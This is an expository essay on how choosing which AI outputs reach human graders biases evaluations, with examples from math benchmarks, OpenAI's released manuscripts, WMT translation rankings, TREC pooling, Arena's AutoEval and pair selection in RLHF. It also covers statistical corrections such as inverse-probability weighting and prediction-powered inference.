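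Research ideas are harder to pick, because nobody can be sure which will work. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited more than 100 natural language processing researchers to write ideas and to review human and AI ideas without knowing which were which. An automatic ranker chose the ideas for one AI group, and a person re-sorted the AI's ideas to choose those for the other. Reviewers gave the human ideas an average overall score of about 4.7 out of 10. The AI ideas scored 0.14 points higher when the ranker chose them and 0.61 higher when the person did.

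The evidence for this apparently large benefit from human picking is weak. The difference of 0.14 could easily be chance (p = 0.64), and the difference of 0.61 just misses the usual significance threshold (p = 0.056). The gap between the two AI groups is 0.47, only about one and a half times its likely standard error. Neither group was a random sample, so the experiment compares two pickers and doesn't show how good the AI's typical idea was.

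The same team later had researchers spend months carrying out ideas from both people and AI, and blind reviewers graded the results. Scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ones. Someone choosing among one-page proposals can judge whether each sounds original and sensible, but the experiments may still fail. Choosing this way favours ideas that read well, and a reviewer who sees only the proposal cannot detect this bias.

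### Graded proofs

MathArena, a project that tests models on new mathematics competitions, has used both kinds of sample. For the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), it had people grade single attempts. According to *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), each of the four judges had competed on a national IMO team or reached the final stage of selection for one. They practised on three problems from the previous year's contest to settle how to grade.

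For the 2025 IMO, MathArena told each model that human judges would grade its proof for accuracy, thoroughness and clarity, and would mark it down for any unexplained step (*MathArena*, 2025). It generated 32 answers to each problem, automatically picked the best, and had the judges grade that one. IMO and USAMO scores therefore measure different things, since a model that did better at the IMO might have done so only because it had 31 more tries at each problem.

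Grading only a model's best answers can still be sensible. Experts take a long time to grade proofs, and a program can discard the obvious failures with little effort. Selection also makes a poor result more informative. "Winning Gold" cites evaluations of both contests in which leading models fell short of even a bronze medal. A model that fails on one attempt might have succeeded on a second, but if the best of 32 attempts fails, either the model rarely wrote a good proof or the selection process missed the good ones. The gold medal claimed for the verification pipeline suggests that models of that period could do much better with more checking, so the earlier failures didn't show the limit of what systems built around those models could do.

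*The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a collection of AI-written proofs, gives some idea of how much typical and best answers can differ in accuracy. In its main set, 35.1% of 190 solutions to USAMO problems were correct, compared with 66.7% of 173 in its best-of-n set. For IMO shortlist problems, the figures were 18.0% and 30.8%. These differences can't be attributed to selection alone, because the sets contain different problems. For example, the main set has 128 shortlist problems and the best-of-n set has 57, and those 57 may be easier.

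### Papers written by AI systems

Competitions at least give every model the same problems, but when a company presents its system's research, it also chooses which problems or papers the experts see.

In 2025, the company Sakana AI sent three papers written by its AI Scientist-v2 to a workshop at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and reviewers scored one of them above the acceptance threshold. People at Sakana had picked the three, and it is unclear how many the system wrote in all, so one in three is not the system's success rate. The result does show that a paper from an AI system could satisfy workshop reviewers, at least when people had chosen which papers to submit.

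AI research agents, which plan and run experiments on their own, can also select results before any person is involved, by running the same experiment many times and writing up the best run. Suppose an agent tests a useless method 20 times, and the scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point. The best run will average about 1.9 points above the method's true score, and a reviewer who never sees the other 19 runs can't correct for the difference. Identical model versions produce the same kind of gain from noise on Arena.

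### The First Proof challenge

In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) tried to test AI on research mathematics before anyone could prepare for it. They published ten questions that had come up in their own work and kept the answers encrypted for a short time. The questions had never appeared publicly before, so a model couldn't have copied the solutions from the internet.

OpenAI tried all ten questions with an internal model and published an attempt at each, so readers could see which problems the model had failed to solve. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI judged that at least five of the ten attempts had a high chance of being correct. Litt, a mathematician quoted in Scientific American, had expected only two or three clearly correct solutions from publicly available models.

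However, the five can't be read as a single-attempt score. For some problems, OpenAI presented "the best of a few attempts, selected by human judgment" and didn't give the exact number. A model that solves a problem 30% of the time will solve it at least once in three attempts 66% of the time. Staff also sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that looked promising, and asked it to expand parts of proofs after experts commented. The model was still being trained during this work. It solved two problems at first and, by OpenAI's estimate, at least three more as training continued, so the ten answers came from several versions of the model.

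OpenAI was open about this and called the process a "fast sprint" that fell short of a controlled evaluation. Its experience also shows the limits of having experts pick answers, since its own staff had trouble telling a correct proof from a convincing wrong one. The company first thought its answer to the second problem was probably correct, then changed its mind after reading the official commentary and outside analysis.

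Other entrants had different amounts of help, and some answers seem to have come from week-long conversations that mathematicians checked. First Proof's rules didn't allow human mathematical input, but according to *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), the organizers didn't enforce rules or grade solutions in that round. They treated it as an experiment and designed the second batch as a formal benchmark, with testing and grading they would do themselves. Howlett (2026) reported in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* that the best model then got six or seven of ten questions basically right. The problems were new, so the results can't show how much OpenAI had gained from selecting answers in February. But the second score is easier to interpret because the organizers ran the test and weren't selling the model.

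### Hundreds of manuscripts from thousands of problems

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI announced ten results found by an internal version of its Astra model. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* put the token cost of finding the solutions at roughly $2,000. Willison (2026), who read the figure as the cost per problem, pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had spent money on without solving them.

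The number of problems the team tried is still unknown. A pseudonymous poster on a mathematicians' social network, theHigherGeometer (2026), passed on a rumour that it was about 500, which would mean a success rate of 2%. If OpenAI had spent as much on each failure as on each success, the ten results would have cost $100,000 instead of $2,000. The rumour may be wrong, but it shows why a mathematician can't estimate the cost of a new result from a price that covers only the successes.

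OpenAI disclosed more when it released 722 manuscripts on October 6, 2026, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the repository states that the company had posed the model roughly 4,000 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result used about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive chat service.

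Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives 9.3%, but the model's success rate could be higher or lower. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported that OpenAI published the results it judged significant enough, so the model may also have solved problems that the company left out. However, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count only 63% of the 372 as claimed full solutions, and another 27% as solutions to special cases. If the full solutions are all correct, they make up about 6% of the problems posed. Leech and colleagues contrast the overall rate with the 45% implied by an earlier OpenAI announcement. Both figures could be accurate if the company used harder problems the second time or applied a stricter standard of significance.

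The success rate may also vary with the kind of problem. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that several mathematicians doubted anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the questions, which were very specific or ran against expert opinion. They suggested that the model had posed these itself. OpenAI didn't answer a journalist's question about this. If the mathematicians are right, the 4,000 problems mix famous open questions with ones the model chose, and the success rate on the famous ones could be much lower or higher than 9%.

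Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reported OpenAI's statement that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, so there may have been little selection among answers to the same problem. An agent that works for hours can write and reject many drafts, but users of a released version would get the same internal selection. Some of the best-known results are exceptions. A proof about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which govern how the prime numbers are distributed, didn't follow the standard procedure, and people edited the text for readability. Leech and colleagues suspect that it took far more than three hours of computing.

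Outsiders can't confirm any of this by running the model, because OpenAI hasn't released it. They also have little of the model's raw output. Leech and colleagues found prompts and compressed summaries of the attempts for only ten of the proofs.

If a reliable checker did the picking, the selection matters less to readers who want to know whether the theorems are true. About 42% of the main results come with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Lean is close to the picker in the table's first row. A proof that Lean accepts is valid even if the model failed a thousand times before producing it.

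Results without a Lean proof are more exposed to selection, because a wrong proof can pass selection by looking right. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day over a sign error in one of them, which also invalidated a construction that the other two used. OpenAI revised another 14, bringing the total to 17 of 722, or 2.4%, but experts could not have read them all in a day, so the true share with errors is probably higher. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven that seemed relevant to him, only one of which had a Lean proof.

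Lean can also accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that all the formal statements in the collection matched the original problems. A related issue arose with OpenAI's September solution to a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the proof checked in Lean didn't correspond to the one in the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution, so the result probably stands.

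Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve. That would show which areas of mathematics are hard for it and how often it succeeds. Even if OpenAI published the model's attempts at only 100 of the 4,000 problems, chosen at random, experts could estimate the success rate to within about six percentage points and see what a typical attempt looks like.

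## Automatic filters that decide what people grade

Human grading takes a lot of time. At the 2025 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), an annual contest for translation systems, people made about 106,000 assessments in 14 language pairs. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports average times of 23 to 101 seconds per assessment, depending on the language pair. In total, the assessments took roughly 2,100 hours, even though the graders saw only some of the systems and about half of the text.

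Organizers and companies often use an automatic score as a prefilter and send people only the outputs it rates highly. When the score and people's preferences differ, the filter can pass an output that people dislike, which the graders will discover. It can also reject an output that people would have liked, and then nobody finds out. Developers who know which score the filter uses can tune their systems to it, making it more common for disliked outputs to pass.

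### Translation contests

In 2024, WMT received more systems than its graders could handle. The organizers ranked them all by AutoRank, which averaged two automatic metrics. MetricX compares a translation with a human translation, and CometKiwi estimates quality from the original text and the translation alone. The organizers then chose 10 to 15 systems per language pair for human grading.

Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues explain in *Preliminary WMT24 Ranking of General MT Systems and LLMs* (2024) that the organizers gave priority to systems that other researchers could reproduce, and that closed systems had to be in the top third to qualify. For English to Spanish, people therefore graded IKUN-C, which had an AutoRank of 3.4, but not the closed system ONLINE-B, which had a better score of 2.7 (1 is best). AutoRank became the official result for every system that people didn't grade.

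The organizers warned that some developers might have used these metrics to build their systems, which would then get "artificially higher scores". One way to do this is Minimum Bayes Risk decoding, in which a system generates many translations of a sentence and keeps the one that a metric rates as most similar to the others. If the contest filters systems with the same metric, the system has already picked translations that tend to score well on it.

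Unbabel's Tower-70B came first on AutoRank for Czech to Ukrainian and for English into Czech, German, Spanish, Hindi, Icelandic, Japanese and Russian. Unbabel also publishes CometKiwi, which is a reason for caution about the ranking but doesn't show that Unbabel tuned its system to the metric.

For 2025, the organizers made AutoRank harder to exploit by averaging five scores, two of them from language-model judges. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) still warns that developers had optimized some systems "for the very metrics we employ". Some entrants had used the organizers' language-model judging method as a training signal. Eleven teams reported using Minimum Bayes Risk decoding.

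Shy-hunyuan-MT, a small model, came first on AutoRank in all but one language pair, but Kocmi and colleagues report that it did considerably worse than the top systems when people graded the translations. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system overall in the human grading, winning in 14 language pairs.

For English to Egyptian Arabic, Gemini ranked only eighth on AutoRank, but the scores averaged into that ranking conflicted. CometKiwi gave Shy-hunyuan-MT 0.658 and Gemini 0.552, while GPT-4.1, as a judge, gave them 75.0 and 84.5. GPT-4.1 also gave its own translations 84.1, the second-highest mark in the table, so it may not have been neutral either.

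AutoRank did limited harm here because the organizers let so many systems through. People graded 18 of the 37 systems for Egyptian Arabic, including Gemini. A filter that passed only the top seven would have removed Gemini. Shy-hunyuan-MT was also a good system for its size, and was in the winning group for ten language pairs among systems that met the contest's limits on size and openness.

The bias does more lasting harm where no human grade replaces the automatic one. People graded only about half of the language pairs, and even in those, systems that missed the cut kept their AutoRank as the official result. Shy-hunyuan-MT's developers have advertised first place in 30 of 31 language pairs, which matches the automatic ranking and not the human one.

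### Choosing which sentences to grade

Organizers can also save money by grading fewer passages from each system, usually picked at random. Zouhar, Cui and Sachan (2025), in *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?*, used human grades from earlier WMT contests to look for a better way to pick them. They tried the passages with the lowest automatic scores, those whose scores varied most between systems, and those whose translations differed most in content. They checked how well the ranking of systems from each subset matched the ranking from the full set.

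Picking the passages with the most varied translations worked best, because grading near-identical translations reveals little about which system is better. But the gains were modest, and some other methods were only slightly better than random choice.

According to the paper's abstract, about 70% of the test data gives the same result as all of it, but according to the introduction, the method matches random sampling with 70% as many human grades. The introduction's claim fits the experiments better, because the experiments were comparisons with random sampling on subsets of 5% to 50% of the data.

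A subset that preserves the order of the systems can still distort the gaps between them. Suppose systems A and B translate 80 of 100 passages identically, and of the other 20, A is better on 15 and B on 5. A leads by 10 percentage points on the full set. If the organizers grade only the 50 passages with the most varied translations, those 50 include all 20 passages where the systems differ, and A's lead doubles to 20 points.

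WMT adopted this method in 2025 and had people grade the half of the test set with the most varied translations. The organizers had already used a program to estimate how hard each news article, social-media thread and speech transcript would be to translate, and kept the hardest. They had too few literary texts to filter this way, and literature received the highest grades. For English to Russian, the best system averaged 94.8 out of 100 on literature and 77.0 on speech. The organizers suggest the missing difficulty filter may be one reason. Another is that graders marked errors, so a translation could score well without capturing the author's style. The speech transcripts also contained transcription errors, so the gap doesn't measure the filter's effect alone.

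### Pooling in document search

Researchers who test search engines have dealt with this problem for decades. They need people to judge which documents are relevant to each query, but a large collection has too many documents to judge. *Searching for Scientific Evidence in a Pandemic* (2021) explains that random sampling doesn't help, because relevant documents are so rare that a sample small enough to judge would typically contain none.

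The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of search evaluations, uses pooling instead. The organizers choose some of the participating systems and take each one's top results for a query, down to a fixed rank. Assessors judge every document in this pool, and the usual scoring counts all other documents as irrelevant. A later system therefore gets no credit for finding a relevant document that none of the pooled systems ranked highly.

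*Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (2026) measured the effect on six families of search systems. For each family in turn, the researchers treated the documents that only that family had found as irrelevant, as if it had not contributed to the pool. They then measured the loss in nDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when relevant documents are nearer the top of a system's first ten results.

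| Test collection | Pairs of systems that changed order | Largest loss in nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| TREC-COVID | 10 | 0.055 |
| FiQA | 8 | 0.033 |
| FinRAGBench-V | 1 | 0.012 |
| NQ | 0 | 0.008 |

The bias was smallest on NQ, where different families tended to find the same documents. A language model made the judgments, so the losses might differ with human assessors. Judging the new documents each time a system was added removed all 19 ranking errors.

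*Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (2022) found that TREC-8, an early collection, still scored new neural search systems fairly. It cites Zobel's earlier finding that a pool's quality depends on its depth and the variety of systems in it. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) points out that unjudged documents are harmful when they affect some systems more than others, for example when every system in the pool looked for exact matches to the query's words. A large number of unjudged documents does not necessarily favour one system over another.

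*Remedies against the Vocabulary Gap in Information Retrieval* (2017) found signs of this bias against a newer method that hadn't contributed to the pools. On several collections, assessors had judged more of the top results from an older, word-based method. Leaving unjudged documents out of the score didn't solve the problem, because the newer method was more likely to have found relevant documents that no one had judged.

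Pooling can also affect the judgments themselves if assessors see the highest-ranked documents first and expect them to be good. According to *Relevance Assessments for Web Search Evaluation* (2022), the organizers of a 2017 TREC task found no sign that their selection method had underrated particular systems, but they didn't test whether the order had influenced the assessors.

### AutoEval

On July 30, 2026, Arena introduced AutoEval, which scores a new model before anyone has voted on it. It uses a reward model, a program that reads a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a numerical score. Arena trained the reward model on millions of past votes, so answers that voters preferred tend to get higher scores.

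To score a new model, Arena takes prompts and answers from its live battles and has the new model answer the same prompts. If the reward model gives the existing answer a number r and the new answer a number q, Arena takes the new answer's chance of winning to be

1 / (1 + e^(r − q))

This has the same form as the Bradley–Terry formula. Arena counts these chances as votes and combines them with human votes on other models to calculate an Arena score. The process takes less than an hour. Arena labels the result an AutoEval score and updates it once enough people have voted.

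Arena tested the method by training a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and scoring the models released after that. The rank correlation with the scores from human votes was above 0.98. Among pairs drawn from more than 40 models, AutoEval picked the better model more than 90% of the time when the two were over 10 points apart, and every time when they were over 15 points apart. Arena was testing its own product, but the test was fair because the reward model wasn't trained on the later votes.

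Arena suggests using AutoEval to "shortlist the most promising models from a large pool" before a full live evaluation. The risk of leaving out the best model depends on how similar the candidates are. Suppose a developer has 100 versions of a model whose true scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, and AutoEval's errors are random with the same standard deviation. AutoEval would then put two versions 10 points apart in the right order about 92% of the time, roughly in line with Arena's results. If the developer sends voters the ten versions that AutoEval scores highest, the best of the 100 will be among them only about three times in four. When it isn't, one of the ten is likely to be almost as good. If the true scores had a standard deviation of 24 points and AutoEval's errors stayed the same, the best version would almost always make the shortlist.

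Systematic errors are more worrying than random ones. Arena calls human preferences "a moving target" and says it has to account for recent changes when it trains the reward model. If a version answers in an unfamiliar style, the reward model may underrate it because past voters saw few such answers. If the developer then discards that version, people never cast the votes that could have corrected the reward model.

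Developers could also train a model to score well on a program like AutoEval, which might produce real improvements. In October 2026, Arena reported that it had trained image models on 5 million votes combined with scores for explicit criteria. The training lifted one of them, FLUX.2-dev, to second place on Arena's live ranking. Live voters could confirm that gain because they saw the new images.

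AutoEval also removes a practical limit on private testing. Each version that Arena tests with people takes up voters' time, but an automatic test doesn't, so a developer could compare hundreds of versions. Fresh human votes would still correct the released version's score, but nobody could learn from them whether voters would have preferred a version the developer had discarded.

### Weighting the grades

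Evaluators can correct for a filter if they know how likely each output was to reach a person. Suppose a company wants to know how many of a model's 1,000 outputs are bad, and an automatic filter flags 100 as suspicious. People grade 50 flagged outputs and 50 unflagged ones, chosen at random within each group:

| Group | Outputs | Graded | Bad among those graded | Estimated bad in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
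| Flagged | 100 | 50 | 40 | 80 |
| Unflagged | 900 | 50 | 5 | 90 |

Among the graded outputs, 45% are bad. This is much higher than the rate among all outputs, because half of the graded outputs came from the flagged group, which makes up only a tenth of the total.

Each flagged output had an inclusion probability, or chance of being graded, of 50/100, or one in two. For an unflagged output it was 50/900, or one in 18. The correction is to divide each grade by its inclusion probability, so that every graded output also stands in for the similar ones that nobody graded:

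estimated bad outputs = 40 / (1/2) + 5 / (1/18) = 80 + 90 = 170

The corrected rate is 17%. The filter missed more than half of the estimated bad outputs, which the company would never have learned by grading only flagged outputs.

Weighting removes the bias, but the estimate is still uncertain. Each bad output in the unflagged sample adds 18 to the estimated number of bad outputs, so the 17% has a standard error of about 3.7 percentage points. A plain random sample of 100 outputs would have done slightly better, at about 3.6. If the company cared only about the overall rate, it should have graded about 13 flagged outputs and 87 unflagged ones, which would have reduced the standard error to about 2.9. Grading so many flagged outputs makes sense if the company also wants to find and fix the bad ones.

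### Prediction-powered inference

Evaluators can also use the automatic score itself to make a small number of human grades go further. In 2023, Angelopoulos, now Arena's chief executive, and four colleagues published a method for this in the journal *Science* under the name prediction-powered inference. For N outputs, of which people grade a random sample of n, the estimate is

(average automatic score over all N) + (average of human grade − automatic score over the n)

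The first part uses all of the outputs but includes the automatic score's mistakes. The second part estimates the average mistake and removes it.

In the example, the automatic score is 1 for a flagged output and 0 for an unflagged one, and people give 1 to a bad output and 0 to a good one. The automatic average is 10%. Suppose people now grade a simple random sample of 100 that happens to match the whole set, with 8 bad outputs among 10 flagged and 9 among 90 unflagged. The filter wrongly flagged 2 outputs and missed 9, so the human average is higher than the automatic one by (9 − 2) / 100, or 7 percentage points. Adding this to 10% gives 17% again.

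Human grades alone would also have given 17%, but the combined estimate varies less from sample to sample. With this filter, 100 human grades give an estimate about as precise as 134 would without it. A more accurate filter would reduce the number of human grades needed even further, because the differences between human grades and automatic scores would vary less.

A poor automatic score can make the estimate worse than one based on human grades alone. PPI++, a later version of the method, addresses this by multiplying every automatic score by a weight estimated from the data. The weight is close to zero if the score doesn't help. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) evaluates language models using a version that works within separate groups of outputs. Research on unreliable automatic judges, such as *Noisy but Valid* (2026), still draws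 on the original method and PPI++.

AutoEval can't use this correction for a model's first score. Arena has no human votes on the new model at that stage, so it can't measure the reward model's error on that model's answers. It can only measure how well the reward model predicted votes on earlier models.

### Outputs with no chance of being graded

Both corrections require every output to have some chance of reaching a person. If the company graded only flagged outputs, each unflagged one would have an inclusion probability of zero, and the company would have no grades from that group to weight. It could estimate that 80 of the 100 flagged outputs were bad, but the other 900 could all be good or all bad, so the overall rate of bad outputs could be anywhere from 8% to 98%. Grading more flagged outputs would barely narrow that range.

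The company also could not assume that the filter was equally accurate on both groups. About 80% of the outputs it flagged were in fact bad, but the company could not tell from that figure how many bad outputs the filter had missed.

The same limit applies to the 19 systems that missed the cut for English to Egyptian Arabic, since the selection rule gave them no chance of human grading. If the organizers had picked just one of them at random for human grading, each would have had a one-in-19 chance. A single system would give a very rough estimate, but by repeating this over many language pairs and years, the organizers could learn how often AutoRank rejects systems that people would have ranked highly.

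## Which answers to compare when human choices train a model

Developers also use human choices to train models, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A model writes several answers to a prompt, and people choose the better of two. The developer uses these choices to fit a reward model like AutoEval's, typically with the Bradley–Terry formula. The developer then trains the original model to write answers that score well, normally with a penalty for differing too much from its starting version. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on the choices without a separate reward model.

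The developer has to decide which model versions generate the answers, how many answers each generates per prompt, which pairs to show people, and which of their choices to keep.

Developers have chosen which answers to compare in different ways. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues had people compare short clips of simulated robots and Atari games. They trained several reward models at once and chose the clips on which the models disagreed most, although this made the results worse on some tasks. For InstructGPT in 2022, OpenAI had people rank four to nine answers per prompt and trained on every pair in each ranking. For Llama 2 in 2023, Meta's annotators compared two answers from different versions of the model. For Llama 3 in 2024, Meta trained only on pairs in which the annotator had marked one answer as clearly better. The prompts vary too. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) note in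 *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that Anthropic's crowdworkers could talk to its models about any topic they liked.

Researchers disagree about whether developers should deliberately choose which pairs of answers people compare. Some want to use the most informative pairs to reduce human labour. Others have shown that the scores a reward model learns can depend on which pairs people saw.

### Choosing pairs for information

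Under the Bradley–Terry model, a single choice between two answers gives p(1 − p) of information about the gap between their scores, where p is the probability that one beats the other. That is 0.25 for an even contest and about 0.01 if one answer wins 99% of the time, so one near-tie gives about as much information as 25 comparisons that lopsided. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) bases a selection method on the same intuition. This argument depends on people judging close pairs as carefully as easy ones. If they just guess on close pairs, Meta was right to drop the near-ties.

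A developer can also choose which annotator to ask. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical overview, treats the pair of answers and the annotator as a joint choice, because some annotators are more consistent than others. It warns that many selection methods rely on reward-model approximations that nobody has fully studied.

*Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) found that adaptive selection beat random pairs when human labels were scarce, and *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports strong results from fewer annotations with two new selection rules. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), by Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, claims the largest saving in labels. Their 9-billion-parameter Gemma model wrote 16 answers to each prompt. A hundred small networks then predicted which answer in each pair would win, and the algorithm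 selected the pair with the most varied predictions for feedback.

This rule favors pairs on which the networks' predictions vary, which are not always near-ties. If all hundred networks give the first answer a 50% chance of being chosen, their predictions don't vary and the pair is a low priority for human comparison. If half of them give it a 10% chance and half give it 90%, the human's choice will show which half is wrong. On a prompt about the sentiment of a comment, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

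With fewer than 20,000 choices, this model did as well against its starting version as a model trained with ordinary RLHF on 200,000. The choice of which answers to compare explains only part of this tenfold reduction. The new algorithm also kept updating the model and comparing its latest answers, while ordinary RLHF took all its answers from the starting model. A version that made these updates but picked two of the 16 answers at random also did much better than ordinary RLHF. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro made all the choices in place of people. The team's forecast of a thousandfold reduction at one million choices extrapolates far beyond the experiment.

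*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of selection better, because both of its methods used fresh answers from the current model. The study trained four models of up to 7 billion parameters on choices made by AI judges. One method picked pairs at random. The other picked the prompts on which the model was most uncertain, and then the pairs with the largest gap in estimated reward. Win rates hardly differed, although the selective method took about 20 times as long per training cycle.

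Selecting pairs did sometimes prevent a loss of benchmark accuracy. In the harmlessness tests with one of the judges, training on random pairs cut the average accuracy of the small Gemma-2B by 9.6 points, while training on selected pairs left it almost unchanged. The results for random pairs had a standard deviation of 15.9 points, so a few runs with very large drops probably account for the average loss. Models could lose accuracy and still have high win rates. With the weakest judge, some won more than 90% of comparisons while their benchmark accuracy fell by more than 10 points.

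Oh and colleagues tested only one selection rule, which favours wide gaps, so their result doesn't refute the argument for near-ties. It does suggest that a developer who already collects fresh answers should compare any selection rule with choosing pairs at random before adopting it.

### When people want different things

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. 60% of people rank A over B over C, and the other 40% rank B over C over A. If everyone chooses according to their ranking, the answers win these shares of comparisons:

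| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

If the developer compares only A and B, A gets the higher score. If the developer adds C, which nobody ranks first, and shows all three pairs equally often, B scores highest, because the fitted scores follow each answer's average win rate, as they do on Arena. The best fit predicts that B beats A 58% of the time, although A actually beats B 60% of the time.

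In practice, how often people see C depends on how often the model writes it. Suppose the developer draws both answers in each pair independently from the model, and let q be the share of its answers that are C. Counting an answer as drawing with itself, A's average win rate exceeds B's by

0.1 × (1 − q) − 0.4 × q

because A does 10 points better than B against opponents A and B, and 40 points worse against C. The difference is zero when q is 20%. If the model writes C more often than that, B gets the higher score, and otherwise A does. Two developers could therefore ask the same people and train their models towards opposite answers, just because one starting model wrote C more often.

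Neither result is obviously wrong. A is the first choice of 60% of people and the last choice of the other 40%, while B is nobody's last choice. But choosing between A and B means deciding how to treat a minority, and here that decision depends on how often the model writes an answer that is nobody's first choice.

*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves a general version of this for DPO. The result is independent of how the developer samples answers only if a single Bradley–Terry model describes the preferences exactly. Otherwise, sampling affects the result even with unlimited data. Asghari and colleagues' simulated judge drew its choices from such a model. Their experiment can therefore show how quickly an algorithm learns one consistent set of preferences, but not whether its choice of pairs would change the result when people disagree.

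That proof assumes the model can learn any mixture of answers. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example in which the model can't learn the ideal mixture. In that example, DPO can make the model's answers worse on average, even with unlimited human choices that follow one Bradley–Terry model. Depending on how often each pair of answers appears, training can have the intended effect, the opposite effect or possibly none.

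### How much satisfaction training can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how bad this can be for users. They give each user a satisfaction between 0 and 1 for every answer, and assume users are more likely to choose the more satisfying answer when the gap in satisfaction is larger. They define distortion as the best average satisfaction that training could have achieved, divided by the average it did achieve. A distortion of 2 means users get, on average, half the satisfaction they could have had.

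An example with invented numbers, adapted from one of their proofs, shows how sampling can cause distortion. Suppose 95% of users get a satisfaction of 1 from answer R, about 0.22 from P and 0 from Q. The other 5% get 1 from Q and 0 from P and R. Users choose an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 in 99% of comparisons. P then beats Q about 70% of the time and gives users four times as much satisfaction on average. But Q beats R 5.9% of the time and P beats R 5.0% of the time, because the minority nearly always picks Q over R but has no preference between P and R.

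If R makes up 98% of the answers that people compare, nearly all the evidence about P and Q comes from comparisons with R, and Q scores higher than P. This does no harm if the model can learn to write R, the best and highest-scoring answer. But suppose the compared answers came from another model, and the model being trained almost never writes R. The penalty for moving far from its starting point then keeps it from learning to write R, so it mostly writes P or Q, and training pushes it towards Q.

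Gölz and colleagues prove that the worst-case distortion of RLHF grows exponentially as users' choices become more decisive. If the developer's choice of one answer in a pair depends on the other, the distortion has no upper limit. Both results concern worst-case populations and samples, so they don't show how much satisfaction real users lose. The exponential result also relies on a large mismatch between the compared answers and what the starting model writes. Researchers don't yet know how bad RLHF can get without that mismatch.

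An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, avoids the dependence on sampling by not giving each answer a single score. It looks for a mixture of answers that wins at least half the time, on average, against any other mixture the model is allowed to produce. In the example with A, B and C, it would choose A however common C was, because A beats each of the others 60% of the time. If users choose their favourite answer over their least favourite 99% of the time, the distortion of Nash learning is at most about 2.34. No method can guarantee lower distortion when each user makes only one comparison and there are many possible answers.

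### Near-duplicate answers

Language models often write almost the same answer several times, which gives that answer extra weight in the comparisons. In the example with A, B and C, suppose the developer adds three copies of B, the leading answer, and shows all six answers equally often. C is now one answer in six, below the 20% threshold, so A overtakes B.

Procaccia and colleagues prove that, with the standard way of fitting a reward model, adding an answer nearly identical to one already in the data can change the scores substantially, even with unlimited comparisons. This problem therefore differs from the one Hays and colleagues study, where a copy of a model gains from luck in a limited number of votes.

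To remedy this, Procaccia and colleagues weight each answer by the share of all possible answers that are closer to it than to any other answer in the data. For example, if the possible answers are points in a square, with data at three corners, the corner between the other two gets a weight of 0.25, and the others get 0.375 each. If someone adds a near-copy beside one of the outer corners, the copy gets 0.395 and the original drops to 0.025. Their combined weight is only slightly more than the original had alone, so the other two corners lose little. Procaccia and colleagues prove that with these weights, a close enough copy hardly changes the scores, as long as people have compared every pair often enough.

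They also tried the method on descriptions of Paris. GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and played three kinds of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Adding near-copies changed the highest-scoring topic from romance to art under the standard method, but barely moved the scores when the weights were used. The researchers designed this case to show the problem, and they acknowledge that it does not show how often duplicates cause trouble in real training data.

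Setting the weights also takes judgement. The developer has to decide how to measure similarity and what counts as a possible answer, whereas evaluators correcting for a filter divide by a probability that they set themselves. An answer unlike all the others gets a large weight even if the model hardly ever writes it. In real datasets, each answer often appears in only one comparison, far fewer than the proof assumes. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar answers first.

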